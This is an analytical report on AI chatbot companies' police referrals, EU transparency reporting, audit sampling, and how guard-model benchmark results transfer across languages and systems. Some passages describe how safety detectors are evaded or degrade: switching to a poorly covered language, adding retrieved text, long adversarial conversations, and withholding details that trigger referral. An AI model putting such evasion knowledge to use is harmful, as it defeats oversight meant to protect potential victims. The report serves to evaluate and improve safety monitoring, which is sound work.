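OpenAI said it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The best available one comes from the press. In May 2026, Wells's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* covered staff who thought the company should tell the police about more users. According to Inshorts' summary of the article, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year.

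At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or 27 to 53 times as many as before. The relaxed referral criteria are an obvious explanation, but several other changes could have contributed.

| Possible reason | Evidence so far | Figure that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More users | ChatGPT's search feature gained about a third more EU users in six months | Conversations examined |
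| Better detection | OpenAI now carries notes about warning signs from one chat to the next | Flags per million conversations |
| More reviewers | Journalists described a review team that could not keep up | Share of flags that staff read |
| More talk of violence | None published | Harmful conversations in a random sample |
| Easier contact with police | OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct contact | Referrals by country |
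| A different way of counting | One case can produce several referrals | Users referred, by type of risk |

Growth in users would explain only a small part of the 27-fold rise, even if worldwide use had doubled in a year. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT search had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The figure was 159 million for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

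The evidence on detection and staffing is suggestive. OpenAI designed its notes on earlier warning signs to improve ChatGPT's replies and hasn't said whether it also uses them to flag conversations for reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had millions of messages to handle. If OpenAI has since hired more reviewers, they would find more cases to refer even under the same criteria.

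The effects of these changes multiply. If conversations rose by 30%, the share the detector flagged doubled, the share of flags staff read tripled, and the share of those cases that led to a referral quadrupled, referrals would rise about 31-fold. Only the last change necessarily means a looser standard for calling the police, and on its own it would have raised referrals from 25 a year to 100.

The two figures may also measure different things. The Journal's is a count of cases and OpenAI's is a count of referrals, and a company that reports one user to both a local police force and the FBI might count two referrals. Rijo notes that one of the two news reports OpenAI linked to as evidence that its referrals had succeeded concerned cyberstalking in Florida, so the newer count may cover a wider range of offences. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing quarterly counts for 2025 and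 2026 under one definition.

OpenAI had around 900 million users, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), notes from an April meeting with European child safety groups. The 200 referrals in the quarter therefore amount to about one for every 4.5 million users. This low rate doesn't show that OpenAI was careful, because the count would be the same whether 150 of the people referred had been planning attacks or only 2.

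Readers should also be careful with small changes in later reports. Even if nothing about the service changed, a quarterly count that averages 200 would often vary between about 170 and 230 by chance.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include "relevant data" and anonymised examples. Rijo points out that the company listed no metrics, so it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The examples would help readers understand the criteria, but OpenAI will choose them and is unlikely to include its worst mistakes.

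### The EU's reporting templates

The European Union already tells companies what to count. Since July 2025, online services other than small ones have had to report using the spreadsheets in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Most services report once a year and very large ones every six months. They must publish each report within two months of the end of the period it covers and keep it online for at least five years.

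Under the templates, a company must report how many decisions it made entirely by automated means, and the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system, such as each classifier. It must explain the measures it chose. It must also report the number of complaints, the median time to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. OpenAI and Anthropic each volunteer much less than this about threats.

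But the regulation suits social networks better than chatbots. It requires companies to report the accuracy of systems that automatically remove content, whereas a chatbot's detector might only select conversations for staff to read. A company could therefore report nothing about the detector that matters most for referrals. Incitement to violence also fits under several headings, including "cyber violence", "illegal or harmful speech" and "violence", so two companies could put the same conversation in different rows.

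The templates have no place for referrals to the police either, although the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. The Commission might need a change in the law to add one, because the templates can only standardize the Act's existing reporting duties.

OpenAI's report for 2024, written before the templates became compulsory, shows why a standard form is useful. Asked for error rates, OpenAI said that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, using a measure that combines precision and recall. That could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71, or from 0.60 to 0.85. Even with the actual scores, readers could not tell how often the system wrongly flagged European users.

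The 2025 report uses the templates, but readers still need the explanations published with it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, and that one piece of content can appear as several actions. Someone who read only the spreadsheet could think that OpenAI had locked out thousands of people it had only warned. The response times for broad categories are medians of medians. If the median response time was 1 hour for 1,000 notices of one kind and 99 hours for 2 notices of another, the reported median for the whole category would be 50 hours.

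OpenAI's and Anthropic's EU figures also cover different parts of their services. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT as a whole, along with its search feature, custom versions, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that the company believes fall under the Act, and says the templates are "not always suitable" for such a service. Anthropic might therefore report a low number of actions only because it counted fewer features.

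The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties this brings (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It will then have to report every six months and assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to society.

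It is less clear how much the designation will reveal about private chats. According to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI calculates its EU user numbers for search alone, and it might argue that the new duties also cover only search. The Act's requirement to break down accuracy by language applies to very large platforms, so it may not apply to a search engine. A chatbot built into a social network can instead come under the network's obligations, and a Commission source gave Grok on X as an example, according to Agence Europe.

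Standard forms don't guarantee good data. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested whether the first harmonised reports from eight large social media platforms followed the rules and agreed with other evidence. They compared the reports with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the platforms had sent to a public EU database. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X typically took 31 days to submit a record, although the law requires submission "without undue delay". YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

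Trujillo and colleagues could find contradictions because they had a second set of data to compare with the reports. Chatbot companies can't publish their users' conversations, but they could give a regulator a record of each ban and referral with the date, country, category and detection method. The regulator could then check the public totals against these records.

### A minimum table

A useful report would let readers follow cases from detection to police referral. The table below gives invented figures for one category, stated intent to harm, covering six months of conversations in one country.

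| Figure | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | 80 million | Everything the detector scored |
| Flags | 40,000 | Conversations, not messages |
| Reviews | 6,000 | Conversations that a person read |
| Actions | 900 accounts | Separate totals for warnings, pauses and bans |
| Considered for referral | 100 users | Everyone whose case reached an investigator |
| Referred | 30 users | Each user once, however many agencies received the case |
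| Outcomes | 6 dangerous, 12 not, 12 unknown | What the police told the company within six months |
| Appeals against actions | 90 received, 12 reversed | Appeals decided in the period |
| Corrections of referrals | 1 | Referrals that the company withdrew or corrected |
| Criteria in force | Version 3, from 1 March | A link to the text and a list of changes |

The company should repeat the table for other categories, such as signs of preparation and extremist content. If the criteria change partway through a period, it should report the figures before and after the change separately, or readers won't know which criteria produced them.

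The 70 users whom investigators considered but didn't refer are as important as the 30 they did. In 2025, the banned Tumbler Ridge account would have been among those not referred. A count of referrals alone leaves out these decisions. If the number of cases considered were published too, outsiders could at least notice a sudden fall in the share referred and ask about it.

Outcomes will be the hardest figures to collect, because the police often have no reason to tell a company what they found and may have legal reasons not to. The company should publish the number of unknown cases. In the example, the share of referrals that concerned a dangerous user is between 20% and 60%, depending on how the 12 unknown cases turned out. If the company left those cases out, it would report 33% and sound far more certain than it was.

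Arrests are a poor proxy for outcomes because the chat itself may be the main evidence, as in the Florida case. A better measure would be whether the police found evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon bought for an attack or signs of a visit to the target.

Publishing small counts could reveal who was referred. If OpenAI divided its roughly 400 referrals in half a year among 6 categories and 40 countries, the average cell would hold fewer than 2. If a report showed one referral in Luxembourg, local journalists might well identify the person. A company could publish the category breakdown for worldwide figures, give only totals for each country, and combine countries with fewer than ten referrals. As a similar precaution, the Canadian bill keeps the circumstances of each notification out of the public version.

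A large company is well able to collect such figures. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 1,633,986 requests from people to see their data in 2024, denied 534 and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. A few hundred referrals should be easier to count than 1.6 million requests, although establishing the referrals' outcomes takes more work.

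### An audit of 1 million conversations

The table shows what the company found but not what it missed. An auditor can estimate both by reading samples. Suppose a detector examines 1 million conversations and flags 1,000. The auditor reads random samples of 200 flagged conversations and 10,000 unflagged ones.

| | Conversations | Sample | Harmful in sample | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
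| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 999,000 | 10,000 | 2 | About 200 |

Precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The detector found about 300 of an estimated 500 harmful conversations, so its recall is about 60%.

That 60% is very uncertain, because half of the calculation depends on 2 conversations. A 95% interval for 2 cases found in a sample of this size runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which means that the detector could have missed anywhere from 24 to 722 harmful conversations:

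lowest recall = 300 ÷ (300 + 722) = 29%

highest recall = 300 ÷ (300 + 24) = 93%

The true range is a little wider, since the 300 is also an estimate. If a report gave only "60% recall", readers wouldn't know that the audit can't distinguish a poor detector from an excellent one.

A bigger sample narrows the range slowly. To estimate the number of missed conversations to within about 20%, the auditor would have to find about 100 of them, which would mean reading 500,000 unflagged conversations. At one minute each, that would take more than 8,000 hours.

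Reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it leaves harm among the lower-scoring ones poorly measured. Suppose the auditor reads 5,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and finds 45 harmful ones, which implies about 180 in that group. The auditor also reads 5,000 of the remaining 979,000 and finds none. By the rule of three, those could still contain almost 590 harmful conversations. The audit would provide a lot of information about near misses but very little about threats that the detector doesn't recognise at all, such as those in slang that wasn't in its training data.

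The auditor's own mistakes can also distort the result. If reviewers wrongly label just 1 harmless conversation in 5,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 2 such errors, enough to account for both of the harmful conversations the auditor found among the unflagged ones. At least two people should therefore check every apparent miss. The auditor must also draw the sample directly from the company's logs, since a company that supplied the conversations could leave out the embarrassing ones.

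Sampling works for harmful text but not for real plans, which are far rarer. If one conversation in a million contains a real plan, only about 1 in 100 random samples of 10,000 conversations would include one. After each attack, the company could instead check whether the attacker had an account and publish whether the detector flagged the case, whether anyone read it and whether investigators considered a referral. This record would be biased towards failures, because it would leave out attacks that a referral prevented, but it would still show whether the company mostly fails to notice dangerous users or notices them and decides not to act.

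### Whether disclosure helps people evade detection

Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing everything, because someone who knows that a detector reads only the last 20 messages, or looks for a particular phrase, can easily get round it. Even a general rule is useful to someone with a real plan, who might leave out the date if they know that giving one triggers a referral.

Cheon and colleagues propose that companies publish their criteria for referring users but not their detection methods. A company could say that it refers users who state an intention to attack and have taken a step towards it, without saying which words raise a score or how it recognises a banned user's new account. OpenAI already publicly describes the types of detection tool it uses, and that description gives an attacker little help in evading them.

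The deciding facts are also fairly easy to guess. Most people would expect trouble after telling a chatbot that they had bought a gun for an attack on a school, and news of arrests has made this more widely known. A user who hides the target and the plan from the chatbot also gets less useful help with them. A published rule will still help some people, particularly those who want to describe violence in detail while staying just within it. That drawback is real but probably small compared with the benefit to the many harmless users who want to know what they can safely write.

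Error rates are harder to publish safely. If a company announced that its detector found 80% of threats in English and 20% in Yoruba, an attacker who spoke both would know to use Yoruba. But Yoruba speakers would benefit from knowing that the detector works badly in their language, especially if it also produces more false alarms. The company could give the detailed figures to a regulator immediately and publish them once it had fixed the weakness or after a set period, whichever came first. Without the time limit, the company could keep the figures secret indefinitely by not fixing the weakness.

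Governments and companies already publish more sensitive information after a delay or as a range. OpenAI reports receiving between 0 and 249 American national security requests in the second half of 2025. It gives a range because the law forbids an exact figure. Anthropic publishes its range after a year's delay. Ranges this wide would not be much use for police referrals, but they show that sensitive figures can be partly disclosed. It is hard to see how an attacker could exploit a national total for the previous half-year.

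### Public reports and confidential audits

A public report lets anyone compare companies and notice changes over time, but the company collects the figures and chooses the definitions. A confidential auditor can read the conversations, apply the criteria independently and look at the cases the company decided not to refer. However, the public has to trust the auditor, whom the company often pays.

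The Digital Services Act requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report, though they can remove confidential information. Once the rules apply to ChatGPT, an auditor could check whether OpenAI's moderation figures are accurate. If ChatGPT also counts as a hosting service, the audit should cover the duty to report threats to life.

Outsiders can check some things without a company's cooperation. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin used OpenAI's reporting form to complain about 20 harmful replies on self-harm and eating disorders, and OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Testing referrals to the police in the same way would be irresponsible, because a convincing fake threat could send officers to someone's door.

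Independent appeals are another check. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes about social media decisions in the year to March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, and it overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed. People are more likely to dispute decisions that seem wrong, so these rates are weak evidence of the platforms' overall error rate. But both are much higher than the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded when Anthropic reviewed its own bans. The disputes are too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason to have someone outside the company review a sample of rejected appeals.

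An audit of referrals has a major advantage over an appeal because it doesn't depend on users knowing that the company reported them. An auditor could take 50 cases that the company referred and 50 that it considered but didn't refer, remove the company's decisions, and ask independent threat assessors to apply the published criteria. If the assessors would have referred 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, the company is following its own rules fairly well. If they would have referred 30 of each, the criteria are too vague or the staff are ignoring them. The auditor could publish the size of each group and how many cases the assessors would have referred without revealing any conversations.

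An audit also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example of 1 million conversations, the auditor reads more than 10,000 harmless chats to find 62 harmful ones. The company should remove names and contact details before the audit and stop the auditor from keeping copies. One careful audit a year of a few thousand conversations, chosen mainly to answer specific doubts about the public figures, is probably a better trade-off than constant reading on that scale.

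## Testing whether evidence carries over between systems

An audit measures one company's detector on that company's users. A company choosing a guard model usually has to rely on figures from elsewhere, such as a developer's benchmark, a study of another chatbot or research on social media. Those figures can be correct for the system they came from but wrong for the company's own.

### What can change

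| What differs | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The study counts praise for an attacker as harmful and the company allows it | Disagreements about the rules look like errors |
| Users | The study used people probing a chatbot's limits and the company serves schools | Flag rates are far too high or too low |
| Base rate | Half of the test cases were harmful | Precision looks much too good |
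| Language | The test was in English and many users write in Arabic | The detector misses more, or flags more harmless chats |
| Conversation length | The test used single prompts | Nobody knows how well the detector reads a long chat |
| Model version | The developer has changed the model or a threshold since the test | The published error rates are out of date |
| Meaning of a score | A score of 0.5 is rare in one system and ordinary in another | The same threshold flags very different chats |

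How often users are flagged for harassment can depend more on who the users are than on the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier flagged the user for harassment in 0.54% to 7.21% of conversations, depending on the model. The models differed most in how often users' first messages were flagged, before any model had replied, and much less in later messages, so most of the gap came from who chose to use each model rather than from models provoking people.

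A developer can also change a detector's behaviour without retraining it. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Polish classifier whose developers corrected its threshold for crime between two versions. On ordinary prompts, precision rose from 67% to 78%. On a test almost entirely of prompts about crime, recall fell from 70% to 56%. Someone who read only one of these results would think the update was plainly better or worse.

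Toxicity scores also vary between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resembled hate speech. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the typical Portuguese sentence but not the typical French one.

### The effect of a lower base rate

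Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A developer tests it on 10,000 cases, 5% of them harmful. A company then runs it on 1 million chats, of which one in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful cases flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 83% | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. Before buying anything, a company can use Bayes' rule to do this calculation with the published recall and false positive rate and its own best guess at the base rate. It should ignore the published precision.

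The recall and false positive rate may not carry over either. Evidence from Poland suggests that false positives can be common in everyday traffic, even though test sets contain more difficult cases. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users and had annotators check each flag against the categories of the model that raised it. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.9% of the prompts, and fewer than 8% of its flags were correct, compared with 14% for the larger version and 11% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model. At the smaller Llama Guard's error rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get about 165,000 false flags daily.

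Bielik Guard's precision was much higher, at 78%, but its developers ran the comparison, and it is designed to detect fewer kinds of harm. The annotators also read only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so the study couldn't measure recall, and a company couldn't use it to tell how many threats any of the models would miss.

### Flag rates of 1% and 28% on the same transcripts

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three moderation systems on the same 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% of them, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%.

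Llama Guard 3 flagged 14 times as many transcripts as OpenAI's model mostly because of its "Specialized Advice" category, not because it found more violence. That category, which treats specialised financial, medical or legal advice as unsafe, accounted for about 90% of its flags, and giving advice is part of a counsellor's job. Without it, Llama Guard 3's flag rate would have been about 3%, close to the other two systems' rates, though this figure is rough because a transcript can fall into several categories.

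Readers can't tell from flag rates which of two systems is stricter on threats until someone has matched the systems' taxonomies. The same is true of two companies' transparency reports.

The study also compared the systems with human judgements of whether a counsellor's response was harmful or inappropriate. Recall was 9% for OpenAI's model, 3% for ShieldGemma and 34% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of acceptable responses it did not flag, was only 51%. It must also have flagged about a third of the acceptable responses, which is hardly better than flagging at random. None of the three was built to judge counselling, so the low recall is partly due to another mismatch of definitions.

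Kim and colleagues tried giving each system another's definitions, but this didn't produce reliable results, and OpenAI's model can't adopt outside categories. People have to relabel the cases instead.

Relabelling a benchmark to fit a different policy can change results substantially. *Iris Content Guard* used two language models to compare the labels in public benchmarks with its own policy, and both models disagreed with the original label on about 16% of items. A classifier that applied that policy perfectly would therefore have seemed wrong on roughly one item in six. The same two models were also among the systems compared on the benchmarks, so removing the disputed items may have inflated their scores.

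Some disagreements are about where to draw the line rather than which categories to include. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent policies across datasets and guard models, and Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content that reasonable policies treat differently. When only "unsafe" counted as a flag, the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged between 23% and 50% of harmless look-alikes in Sabadin and colleagues' tests, depending on the language. Counting "controversial" as well raised the range to between 68% and 85%.

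### Guard models on unfamiliar rules

The gaming company Roblox has 25 content categories, including some that few other companies need, such as directing users off the platform. For *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), policy experts labeled 2,872 examples under those rules. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85% on a well-known public benchmark but 3.5% on the Roblox set. WildGuard's fell from 86% to 15%. Roblox's own model scored 80%, but most of that depended on synthetic training examples, many of which its engineers had generated from Roblox's policy. A version trained without them scored 20%.

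These scores don't show that Llama Guard can't recognise a threat, because only 34 of the 2,872 examples concerned threats, bullying or harassment, and 90 concerned terrorism or violent extremism. A company interested in those subjects would need the results for each category, and 34 examples would be too few for a reliable result.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models against rules taken from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. The harder cases were forbidden requests rewritten to sound like ordinary professional or official enquiries. Nine of the ten systems with fixed categories caught less than a quarter of these. The tenth caught 47% but also flagged 45% of the harmless requests. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, caught 72% with almost no false positives.

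That is good evidence for giving the detector the rule, but it overstates how well the model would do in practice. The researchers supplied the one relevant rule with each request, whereas a working detector has to find it among many. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did badly at that task in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Among the simpler requests, the smaller model also wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones.

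### Languages and dialects

Concern about dialect began with an earlier generation of classifiers. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. These findings are why people now test for dialect, but the figures don't describe current guard models.

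The newer evidence is more limited and less consistent. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter's error rate on harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for one of the dialects, while another filter was slightly worse at catching harmful prompts in dialect. Training on a balanced mix of dialects removed much of the problem. A shortage of examples is a plausible cause, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American Language at well under 1% of the documents in major training datasets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, were 4% less accurate on African American Language. That might affect how a chatbot replies, but it is weak evidence about who gets flagged.

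The gaps between languages are larger and better measured. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or insults and on harmless sentences that look hateful. The table gives results for two guard models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
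|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| German | 16% | 31% | 6% | 65% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

Both models protect Hindi speakers least, but if a company published only false positives, Hindi speakers would seem to get the best service. PolyGuard's training languages include Hindi and Arabic, so a language's presence on a developer's list is weak evidence that the model works in it. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to this larger one helped a great deal in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and Hindi, so a better model can widen the gap between languages.

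Both models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, so the percentages would probably differ for threats. The researchers also work for a company that builds safety systems. But they published both false positive and false negative rates and compared the systems with native speakers, who did reliably better in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

A detector's errors can also depend on whom a statement is about. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, inserted the names of seven groups, such as Muslims and women, into the same 421 sentences. All four language models tested had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two missed hate against women more often than the same words about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models tended to explain the missed statements as personal dislike of an individual. Giving them a definition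 that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A threat detector that made the same error could misclassify a man's threats against his ex-wife as a private quarrel.

Differences in false positives between groups also mostly disappeared when the comparison used only the identical sentences. The apparent unfairness came mostly from the full test set, which contained reclaimed slurs for some groups and not for others.

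### Longer conversations

Guard models can change their verdict when someone adds harmless text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by attaching Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a chatbot does when it looks something up. Averaged over five models, the verdict on the request changed in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Verdicts on the chatbot's replies changed in 8.4% of cases.

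Adding one encyclopedia passage caused most of the drop in detector performance, and adding more made little difference, so length alone was not the main cause. Pasting in a news article could therefore impair a detector as much as hours of chat. But encyclopedia passages differ from a chat history, so a company would have to test real conversations to learn how earlier messages affect detection.

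Chatbots' own safety behaviour can also weaken as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model that handled the first harmful request well might not do so later if the user persisted. The study doesn't claim that length alone caused the decline. Its safety judge was Llama Guard 4, which in the Wikipedia experiment changed its verdict on 24% of users' requests, more than any other model, though it was steadier on replies. Researchers who measure safety over long conversations need to check that the judge's standards aren't changing too.

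Images make the task harder still. *LLaVAShield* (2025) tested conversations that combined several turns with images, and OpenAI's moderation model had a recall of only 23%. A company that chose a detector for its results on single text prompts may find that it performs much worse on these conversations.

### What carries over from social media

Most large studies of moderation are of social media, and their general findings carry over to conversational AI better than their numbers do. Classifiers confuse rude language with hatred and quotation with endorsement, and both mistakes are just as easy to make in a chat. Differences between languages probably carry over too. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but a comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

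Thresholds and flag rates don't carry over from Twitter to chatbots, because people use Twitter to address an audience and chatbots to get things written for them. A classifier trained on posts will therefore flag many requests for offensive jokes or villains' speeches, as happened with the harassment flags in Zeng and colleagues' study. It may also miss a calm question about a building's entrances, because few people post such questions publicly.

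Evidence about remedies carries over least well, because studies of removing posts or reducing their reach measure how many people see harmful content, and in a private chat only the user sees it.

### A procedure for adopting a detector

A company can follow six steps before it relies on a detector that someone else tested. The sample sizes assume that about one chat in 10,000 is harmful.

| Step | Data needed |
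|---|---|
| Match definitions | 200 cases from the original test |
| Relabel a local sample | 400 flagged chats, 10,000 random chats without labels and about 100 known harmful ones |
| Recalibrate | 300 labelled chats, at least 50 of them harmful, and as many again to check the result |
| Run silently beside the old system | Two weeks of traffic, and 200 chats from each kind of disagreement |
| Compare errors by group | 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases for each group |
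| Retest on a set date | 400 recent flags and the fixed test set |

To match definitions, two reviewers relabel the 200 cases under the company's policy. If 16% of the labels conflict, the true rate is probably between 11% and 21%. The company should then leave out categories it doesn't use and recalculate the published results on the remaining cases.

The 400 flagged chats give local precision to within about 5 percentage points. The 10,000 random chats give the false positive rate without anyone having to read them. When only one chat in 10,000 is harmful, almost everything the detector flags is harmless, so the share it flags is nearly equal to the false positive rate. An estimated rate of 1% would be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

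With 100 harmful chats, a measured recall of 80% is accurate to within about 8 points. Those chats have to come from sources other than the detector being tested, such as the old system, past investigations or examples written by staff, and they will underrepresent any kind of harmful chat that all those sources miss. A small service may never collect 100, in which case it should treat the published recall as unconfirmed and set a low threshold for review.

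Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the labelled chats:

corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

Here *b* moves every score up or down, as the earlier correction for base rates did, and *a* corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. This matters because calibration often fails on new data. The models in *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right. Even in the best case, their estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets.

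*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that as few as 50 labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration. For threats, 50 random chats would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so reviewers again have to sample across the range of scores and weight the results. The method also assumes that the detector still ranks chats correctly, so no choice of *a* and *b* will fix one that ranks Arabic chats almost at random.

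Good calibration isn't enough either. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a useless predictor can look well calibrated if its average score matches the base rate. A detector that gave every chat a score of 0.01% would pass a calibration test on this traffic without identifying anyone.

In a silent run, the new detector scores live traffic but doesn't affect replies or accounts. Suppose the old system flags 10,000 chats in two weeks and the new one flags 12,000, with 8,000 in common. Reviewers read 200 of the 4,000 chats that only the new system flagged and find 20 harmful. They read 200 of the 2,000 that only the old one flagged and find 4 harmful. Switching would therefore flag about 400 harmful chats that the old system missed, lose about 40 that it flagged, and add 2,000 flags overall. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how many harmful chats both systems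 miss. Reviewers must act on any urgent threat they find during the run, whatever the test plan says.

Sabadin and colleagues provide sample sizes for comparing groups. If most groups have an error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per group. Each of the two kinds of error needs its own sample, so testing ten languages takes 4,000 cases to detect a 20% rate and 16,000 to detect a 15% rate. There won't be that many real harmful chats, so native speakers will have to write many of the examples, preferably using the same situations in every language.

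Smaller tests will show gaps that don't exist. If a system had the same true error rate of 10% in ten languages and was tested on 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about 9 points on average by chance. To check whether an observed gap could be due to chance, the company can shuffle the results between languages many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

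Besides testing after each update, the company should retest at least every six months, because slang changes even when the software doesn't. Reading 400 recent flags gives about an 80% chance of noticing that precision has fallen from 50% to 40%. When it adopts the detector, the company should schedule the first retest, and it should keep the old detector in working order until that retest is done.
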